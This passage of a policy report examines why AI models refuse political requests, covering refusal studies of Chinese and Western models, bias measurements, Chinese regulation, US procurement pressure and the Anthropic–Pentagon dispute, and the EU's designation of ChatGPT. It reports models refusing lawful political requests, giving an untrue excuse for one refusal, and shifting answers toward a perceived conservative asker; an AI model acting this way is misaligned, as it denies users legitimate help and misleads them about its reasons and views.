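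The Board also tested only in English, used only two prompts for critical material, and chose the ten places deliberately instead of at random. It told each model to "follow the user's instructions exactly", which may have reduced refusals. Developers have since replaced the models, so the percentages describe those available in March 2026, not current ones. The study's firmest result is that several major models, from different companies, were much less willing to criticise some governments than others.

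### Left and right

A model can favour one political side by taking its positions or by refusing the other side's requests. There is little evidence on refusals. The one-sided refusals in the small 2024 trial favoured American progressives, but the 2025 acceptance rates don't separate left from right, so they don't show whether that has changed.

Researchers have measured models' political positions far more often than their refusals, usually by giving them questionnaires designed for people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2024 Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models and found that most answers were left of centre. In 2025 Promptfoo scored leading models on 2,500 political statements and placed all of them left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

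Newer measurements also show a left lean but make it harder to interpret. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with three instruments. The models scored between −0.42 and −1.23 on the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements, where −2 is furthest left. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on at least 75 per cent of 293 survey questions that divide Americans by party.

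The researchers then presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, and the answers moved to the right. The models that had started furthest left tended to move the most, but six models are too few to be sure of this correlation, and a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. The researchers conclude that a political test partly measures how a model adapts to who seems to be asking. A lean that changes with the audience does not look much like a fixed ideology that a company has programmed.

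Whether a model appears to favour a side also depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties, with their votes on real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, they agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which shows caution about change rather than a political lean. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98 per cent of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50 per cent of the time, so it is hard to say that Mistral's model had a position at all.

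A neutral score can be equally misleading. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models tend towards the libertarian left on the Political Compass. Its design moves a model's score towards the centre if the model picks answers by format rather than content, so a score near the middle may show only that the model did not engage with the statements. Evaluations of Grok conflict. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

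Conservatives are therefore right that most Western models lean left on standard questionnaires, and a company that promises balance ought to explain why. But these questionnaires do not show that the models withhold help from conservatives. A model that agrees with a progressive statement may still write a good speech against it, and someone who needs that speech will care more about its quality than about the model's questionnaire answer.

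### What Chinese law requires

China is a useful comparison because its law requires developers to restrict political content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Before a company launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to the regulator, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

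The regulator has also audited how models respond to politically sensitive questions, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and others had improved their blocking of sensitive content. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

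Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in versions from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that it had censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

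Pan and Xu then tested other explanations. If Chinese-language training data caused the refusals, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, or built for a different market, they should also have done worse on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap narrowed considerably on those. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, was the only one tested in a version released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the law causing the refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove causation.

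Counting refusals also misses much of what the Chinese models do. Some answers in the study were completely wrong, including one that described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused outright to comment on only 1.9 per cent of 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 11.1 per cent of the topics that received a reply, the model's reasoning addressed the subject but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. In the study by Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of the Wikipedia pages on subjects sensitive in China. These studies used different tasks and versions of DeepSeek, so there is no single censorship rate to compare with a Western model's.

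### The same petition in different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, made a more precise comparison. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Any difference in refusals therefore had to come from the location. They tested four Chinese models and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

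| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi provided a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names, Kimi declined and directed the user to official channels.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to research and write alone, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often leave criticism of the government online but remove posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern, refusing 59.7 per cent of requests to organise and 32.6 per cent of requests to express a view. They refused even requests to organise support for the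 government 53.7 per cent of the time.

The models were also less selective than the human censors, refusing 41.7 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly identified such criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time, so those three could usually tell the difference but refused anyway. A developer that is penalised for allowing too much, but not for refusing too much, has an obvious reason to accept this result. However, the researchers could not rule out that the refusals were a side effect of ordinary safety training.

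In Chinese, the Chinese models often gave soft refusals instead of open ones. Deflections and heavily qualified answers made up 23 per cent of their political responses in Chinese, but only 2 per cent in English. The gap in outright refusals between China and foreign countries was also much smaller in Chinese, and counting the deflections restored only part of it.

Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' extra refusals seemed to be concentrated in politics, by 18.4 percentage points, but randomly dividing the eight models into two groups would produce a gap at least that large about 24 per cent of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap disappeared. This matters for ranking countries by how much their models refuse, because the difference between the countries'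 models is clear for requests about politics in China but much less clear for political requests in general.

### Legal duty and company choice

If a law causes refusals, they should concentrate on the subjects the law protects and appear in competing companies' products. The Chinese data largely fit this. In the 2025 test of controversial prompts, only DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused to set out the arguments for a position, and all of those refusals involved subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or Taiwan. In paired scenarios about international conflicts, *Poli-Bias* similarly found that two Qwen models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent.

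Refusals under the Chinese rules also seem to be more consistent. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 pages in some rounds and refused them in others. DeepSeek did so for seven pages in English and three in Chinese. A fixed blocklist could produce that consistency no matter who ordered it, so this is only supporting evidence.

The Western models share no such pattern. On the Board's requests for criticism, they ranged from refusing nothing to refusing most requests about restrictive countries, and two models from the same company could differ widely in how often they refused. This is what one would expect if each developer makes its own choices and some results are accidental.

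Yet in some results the Western and Chinese patterns look so alike that a reader could not tell from them which company answers to the Cyberspace Administration. In the Board's test, the two DeepSeek models had almost the same refusal rates as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than any of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 also cited Saudi law when it refused a flyer against the Saudi government, although a Chinese developer has no evident duty to enforce that law.

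Nearly all of the American models' refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment concerned organising in China. Judging by the published rates, the models refused about 45 per cent of requests to help organise lawful, peaceful action there, and almost none elsewhere. When the action opposed the government, they refused about two-thirds. No Chinese regulator had to approve these models. Their developers may have wanted to keep users out of danger, or the models may have learned this pattern from training data that includes Chinese state media. Either way, a Chinese activist who asks an American model for help with a petition may get an answer much like the one Chinese law requires.

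### What outputs show about motive

A sudden change is the closest thing to evidence of motive in a model's output. Dai and colleagues found two such changes in 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one group of pages about Israel rose from 20 to 60 per cent, during intense news coverage of the war in Gaza. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill that allowed private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change in its models.

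The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but say they can only speculate about the reason, so their findings do not establish that OpenAI was reacting to political pressure or the fear of lawsuits. The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from just two pages, and models' answers vary by chance. To check for this, the researchers ran some of the abortion pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers, so the refusals were not due to chance. However, the researchers had not run the same 100 trials before the change, and GPT-5 did not become more restrictive about Israel when GPT-4.1 did.

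OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 5.2 per cent of pages on topics sensitive in China, the highest rate for any subject in the study. It usually flagged them for violence, so the high rate is weak evidence that an American company was protecting Beijing. A filter that reacts to descriptions of violence will flag many accounts of political repression, regardless of who was responsible. It also flagged a page about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died.

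Models' explanations for refusals are useful mainly when researchers can check them. GPT-4.1's explanation for not repeating the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" was that it was too long, but the model repeated longer pages more than 380 times during the study. This makes length a doubtful explanation but doesn't show the real reason.

Output tests can rule out some innocent explanations. If a model refuses a request about one country but answers the same request about another, general caution doesn't explain the refusal. Asking the model to classify a request shows whether it recognises a distinction that it fails to apply when responding. Repeating the tests over time can date a change closely enough to compare it with a new law or an official's letter. But the same outputs could result from a government order, a company's fear of one, concern for users' safety or a mistake in training.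 Telling these causes apart would require the developer's instructions to its raters, messages between the company and officials, or testimony from people involved.

How much this matters depends on the definition of censorship. A critic who judges refusals by their effect on users needs only the outputs, and can use the Board's figures to make a good case against several models. Under Messina's definition, someone must have meant to suppress the flyer, and under the third view, a government must have been behind the refusal. In China's case, published rules and a regulator's reports on its own enforcement supply much of the evidence missing from the outputs, but these measurements include nothing equivalent for Western models.

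## How the US government presses on model behaviour

A model's outputs rarely show why it refuses, so evidence of government influence comes mostly from orders, contracts and letters. In the United States, both parties have produced such evidence. Republicans accuse the Biden administration of pushing AI companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration has openly set conditions on the political content of the models it buys. It also excluded Anthropic's Claude from military systems after the company refused to drop two limits on military use.

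### The charge against the Biden administration

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It told agencies to act against "algorithmic discrimination", such as software that rejects loan applicants because of their race, and it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, published a report called *The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*. The report accused the administration of also trying to control what AI would write.

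The accusation has some basis. A developer that wants to reduce "harmful bias" in a chatbot will probably train it to avoid certain statements, including some lawful opinions. A company may also find it hard to ignore a request from a government that is reading its test results and deciding how to regulate it.

On 13 March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 companies. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, but also Adobe and the chip maker Nvidia, which don't run platforms for speech. He asked for five years of documents about "the moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs or outputs. The request covered the companies' contacts with the Biden administration, their internal discussions of those contacts and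 their exchanges with third parties.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index that runs to July 2026, lists the letters as requests for information, though Engadget called them subpoenas, which would have been legally binding. The index shows no later subpoena about Biden-era pressure on AI. The committee did subpoena OpenAI and xAI about their communications with "foreign censors", among whom it counts the European Commission. In *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the committee reminded them and eight other companies to produce such communications.

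The House Judiciary Committee does not appear to have published evidence that any Biden official coerced an AI developer. As of August 2026, its *Reports* list included nothing on AI companies after the December 2024 report, which came out three months before Jordan asked the 16 companies for their documents. Anyone who took the accusation to court would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because an executive order on discrimination doesn't connect an official to a particular refusal. The one-sided refusals that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama found in February 2024 fit the companies' own caution as well as they fit the committee's theory.

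Defenders of the Biden administration distinguish criticism from coercion. DiResta (2025), in *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime*, argues that officials are engaging in politics when they complain, but cross a line when they use regulatory power to make a private company do what they want. Jordan cited a letter from Google as proof of censorship, but DiResta thinks the letter undermines Jordan's case. Google wrote that Biden officials had pressed it about Covid-19 posts that broke none of its rules, but that it had continued to set and enforce its policies independently. The letter dealt with people's posts, so it offers little evidence about AI.

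Another defence is that Biden never tried to stop companies from releasing models to Americans. The Next Web (2026) notes that the administration's final rule on AI exports would have restricted sales of chips and model weights to certain countries, but did not block domestic releases. This addresses the fear of a licensing system but not the narrower complaint that officials pressured companies over bias.

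The committee's own letters may also have put pressure on the companies. In them, the committee asked about the ordinary work of building a language model, as Andrew Bailey did in his letters from Missouri. A company that expects to hand Congress its internal messages about moderation has a reason to moderate less, or at least to write less about it.

### The "Preventing Woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two conditions, the Unbiased AI Principles, for the large language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both conditions.

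The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

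Readers disagree about the order partly because its opening and its operative text differ so much. The opening calls DEI an "existential threat" and condemns critical race theory and "transgenderism". The rest reads like an ordinary procurement document and never defines DEI. Rozenshtein treats the opening as political rhetoric with no binding force. He considers the order's two principles mostly sensible, though he would replace the word "objective" with a requirement for verifiable claims and clear sources.

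The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, thinks the order's opening shows how officials will apply the rest. Its *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the administration pretends to value impartiality in the order but expects companies to adopt its own beliefs, including that climate change is not real and that the government should not recognise transgender people. It adds that the phrase "partisan and ideological judgments" is so vague that an agency head could invoke it against almost anything.

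Suppose a civil servant asks a government chatbot whether diversity programmes improve hiring, and the model summarises the research, including its gaps. That answer meets the first principle, but whether it meets the second may depend on who checks. Rozenshtein's "weak" neutrality would allow the summary, while an official who took the opening seriously might regard any favourable study as dogma.

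Neither principle forbids refusals. A refusal to discuss diversity programmes is on its face neither false nor partisan, so a nervous vendor may consider it safer than an answer. The Brennan Center expects that some companies might add filters to block subjects that could anger the administration, and warns that such filters are crude. It cites ChatGPT, which refused questions about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but answered them when the user added his middle initial. It worries more about companies steering answers, for example by training a model on articles that deny climate science, because users would have no sign of the change.

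### From the order to the contracts

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, which told agencies how to apply the principles. At a minimum, an agency should obtain the vendor's usage policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases it can ask for more, such as details of post-training and bias tests. A vendor can meet most of these requests with paperwork, without retraining its model.

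The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, went further in its drafts. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the March 2026 draft would have required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a system complied with the Unbiased AI Principles. The June draft dropped the qualifier, so contractors would have to ensure compliance.

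Many contractors resell or adapt other companies' models, and they objected that they couldn't promise this. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes an industry coalition's argument that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, wanted GSA to disclose how it would judge models against the principles, which is reasonable because companies could lose a contract for failing.

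The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, so it applies until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

The clause keeps only part of the Unbiased AI Principles. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the name has mostly disappeared, and so has the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Most of the truth-seeking principle survives in a weaker form. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty.

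The neutrality principle still applies, but less directly. The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. Vendors no longer have to promise neutrality, but they can still lose business over an answer that an official considers ideological.

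Vendors must also tell the government within seven days if a material change makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens the model's guardrails. Under the clause, some guardrails are therefore part of what the government is paying for. If the government terminates a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order.

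The clause may also affect usage policies. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service.

The Pentagon kept the full principles. On 20 October, a day after the GSA clause took effect, its contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent military buyers three templates. Harper describes one for choosing which disclosures a purchase requires, one for telling vendors which documents to submit, and one with contract language. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but that each part of the Pentagon could adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. The guidance also allows for resellers knowing less about a model than its developer does.

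The order remains in force throughout the government, but its effect depends on the contract. A vendor under GSA's clause mainly has to make reasonable efforts at accuracy, undergo the government's tests and give notice of changes. A vendor to the Pentagon may also have to document its compliance with both principles and accept contract terms that enforce them.

### What the Constitution lets the government buy

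A federal law requiring every chatbot to avoid "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would probably violate the First Amendment. The government has more freedom as a customer. An agency hiring a speechwriter, for example, does not have to give equal treatment to applicants who want to attack its policies.

Rozenshtein bases his defence of the order on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about federal money for family planning. The government had barred funded projects from offering abortion counselling. The Court upheld the rule because a government that pays for a programme may define what the programme covers, and clinics remained free to discuss abortion outside the funded project.

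In 2013, the Supreme Court limited the conditions the government can attach to funding. Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In a case brought by the Alliance for Open Society International, the Court struck down this requirement because it controlled what a group professed as its own belief, which went beyond the work the government was paying for. In another case, the Court held that officials could not end a rubbish collector's contract because he had criticised them.

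Rozenshtein thinks the order is on the *Rust* side of this line. He treats the two principles as product specifications, like a rule that army boots must be waterproof. They apply to the model the government buys, and the order doesn't make OpenAI or Google endorse anything or change what they sell to others. This is a good argument about the order as written. A company that supplies a cautious, balanced model to the Department of Labor can still offer the public a model with strong progressive opinions, if it can afford to maintain both.

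### One model for two customers

Many developers may not want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a company that has to satisfy an important customer may find it simpler to change the model for everyone. The condition would then affect what the public reads, even though the government had bought only its own copies. The Brennan Center gives the example of a student researching climate change with ChatGPT, who would probably get much the same answers as an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency.

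Rozenshtein takes this objection seriously. He writes that if maintaining separate models were infeasible, the order might violate the 2013 ruling, either by controlling the developer's own speech or by interfering with the public's right to receive information from the model.

He has two answers. The order targets judgments that developers "intentionally encode", so it seems aimed at post-training, not at the values a model absorbs from its training data. A developer can also tune one base model differently for different customers much more cheaply than it can build a second one. Bladon and Bent give this some support, since they found that post-training largely determines which political preferences a model shows. But tuning still takes work, and developers have to test and update a separate government version along with the public one.

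Rozenshtein also answers that vendors can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. If disclosure is enough, a company need not change either version. He even hopes the order will encourage more developers to publish their system prompts.

This second answer seemed more convincing in August 2025, when he gave it, than it does under the GSA clause. Disclosure shows how a developer built its model, but the clause also lets officials test the model's output and stop using the model at any time. A developer could publish every instruction and still fail a test for "unsolicited ideological content". GSA hasn't used the clause long enough to show whether officials will apply such tests fairly, and its wording gives them a lot of discretion.

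Critics expected the administration to use that leeway. In July 2025 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged the heads of AI companies to resist the order, which he considered unconstitutional. The Brennan Center described a scenario in which a chatbot's answer offends the administration and spreads online, and officials then threaten the developer's contracts. It noted that Trump had recently threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's company SpaceX after the two men fell out. It also noted that Amazon had sued the first Trump administration, claiming that it lost a $10 billion Pentagon contract because its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned The Washington Post.

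Such a threat would be much harder to defend than the order itself. Choosing a model that suits an agency's work falls under *Rust*, but cancelling a contract because a public chatbot insulted the president would punish speech outside the contract. Rozenshtein would probably agree, because he says the order's merits depend on the government following it and not using procurement "as a cudgel" against companies it considers too left-wing.

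A developer might give in before the threat is made. In the month of the order, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and larger contracts could follow. About a week after the order, the Brennan Center said it was too early to tell how companies would respond, but that some might simply advertise their models as neutral and change very little.

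### Pressure outside the contracts

Officials have also pressed AI companies without using contract terms. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through states such as California. Sacks was complaining mainly about the company's lobbying against a ten-year ban on state AI laws and for a California law on large AI developers.

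According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the backlash with a statement about how much the company agreed with the White House. He pointed to its federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI plan and its hiring of former senior Trump officials, and quoted Vice President JD Vance. Axios observed that AI companies have a lot to lose if they fall out with the administration, including contracts and influence over policy.

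Amodei's reply to Sacks's criticism of Anthropic shows how carefully a developer may respond to a powerful official who has made no specific threat. None of this shows that Anthropic altered Claude. Officials are free to criticise a company, which may answer by looking for common ground.

In 2026 the administration also began to examine new models before they are released. Techdirt describes a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release. The White House uses classified benchmarks to test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them, and shares the model with agencies and trusted companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics fear the administration could use such a system to block models whose output it considers "woke", or to extract other favours.

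That fear goes beyond the evidence, because the announced tests concern hacking, and a government has good reason to know whether a new model can hack into hospitals. But because the criteria are classified, a developer would struggle to show that politics was the cause if officials delayed its release. Saif Khan, who advised Biden's Commerce Department on technology, told Politico that the administration's approach was "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Next Web quotes him as saying that it amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and did far more damage than anything Biden had planned. Khan is partisan, but his comparison is awkward for Republicans who considered Biden's safety reporting a step towards censorship.

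### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted the company to place fewer restrictions on the use of its model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, the contract barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These were usage-policy limits, although a developer can also train a model to refuse such work.

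In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon could have bought another model, since under *Rust* a customer that wants no restrictions need not accept them, just as one that wants a neutral chatbot need not buy a partisan one. But on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days at most. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says that the government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology,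 and that GSA released its first draft clause soon afterwards.

The Pentagon made two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the company challenged them in different courts. A federal court in Northern California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On this reasoning, the Pentagon had gone beyond choosing which product to use.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, because the Pentagon had acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems, or letting its contractors do so, created a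 security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The government has a practical argument for excluding a supplier like Anthropic. A military planner needs to know that a system will work during an operation, and a supplier with strong views about autonomous weapons might train the next version to refuse. But every developer can change its models. If that ability is enough to justify exclusion, the government could use the same argument against any company whose usage policy it dislikes.

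Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition of 13 October, which asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

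Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit more uses of Claude, not that it suppress any text, so "censorship" is an awkward word for what the government wanted. If the California court is right, however, the government did try to punish the company for its speech. People who think developers may set their own rules have reason to worry about both this case and the "woke AI" order, which set limits on a model's political content, because in both a developer could lose government business for following its own judgement.

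The exclusion may also reach beyond the Pentagon's own systems. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The ruling concerns Claude's place in the Pentagon's supply chain, but a contractor might find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that its military work doesn't involve Claude. Anthropic would then lose private customers because of a government decision, even though no official had told them what to buy.

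On 20 November 2026 the request for a rehearing was still pending, and the designation remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed a smaller panel of its judges that had sided with the executive branch.

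## How regulators and speech laws outside the United States reach Western models

The US government can influence AI companies as a large customer. Most other governments have to use other means, such as passing laws that a company must obey to keep its users in the country, or complaining about an answer and waiting for the company to react. A government that controls its national press can also affect models without contacting any company, because developers train on what that press publishes.

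### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on companies that carry, store or help people find content online. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function alone at 159.1 million.

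By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from its service and algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits, publish a record of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. It risks fines of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

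Some of these duties concern speech that is already illegal. Under the DSA, illegal content is anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. That includes Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany and France but legal in the US under the First Amendment.

The duties on elections, public security and well-being extend to lawful speech, which can affect all three. Suppose ChatGPT often gives voters the wrong date for an election. The mistake is lawful, but OpenAI would have to treat it as a risk. It could correct the answers and link to the electoral authority, or it could train the model to refuse questions about elections. Refusing is cheaper and easier to demonstrate to an auditor. The DSA could therefore lead to refusals of lawful requests even if no official asks for them.

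The DSA also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much. Fundamental rights include freedom of expression and information, so OpenAI should also assess the risk created by a chatbot that won't discuss an election. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the DSA names media pluralism as well, and they think OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Approved researchers could use their access to study refusals, which might produce some of the evidence about why models refuse that outside tests cannot.

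### Search answers and conversation

The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT writes. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election, where a request to name the candidates should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate "any related system" as well as the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might qualify as a related system, though they compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its private messages. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that a model answering from its training data does the same job as a search engine because people ask it the same questions for the same reasons.

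They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, and the model itself decides when to search. If the narrow reading is right, the law could cover a question one day and not the next, and the user might not notice. The boundary may matter less in practice, because OpenAI uses the same models for search and ordinary conversation, so any caution it trains into them for search answers would probably appear in conversation too.

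Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's categories. A regulator can compare a social network's written content rules with what the network removes, but some of a chatbot's rules exist only in how its developer built it. This is a serious problem for the DSA, which relies on companies' descriptions of their own risks, because OpenAI may not know why its model refuses a particular request.

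The Commission could have labelled ChatGPT a "platform" rather than a "search engine". Stan notes that a safe harbour protects platforms from liability for what users upload, and that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content. The Commission avoided that implication, which would have helped OpenAI in court. The company in *Garcia* faced a similar question about whose speech a chatbot produces.

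### What enforcement has looked like so far

Republicans in Congress count the Commission among "foreign censors". In September 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to a €120 million fine, the first under the DSA, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens.

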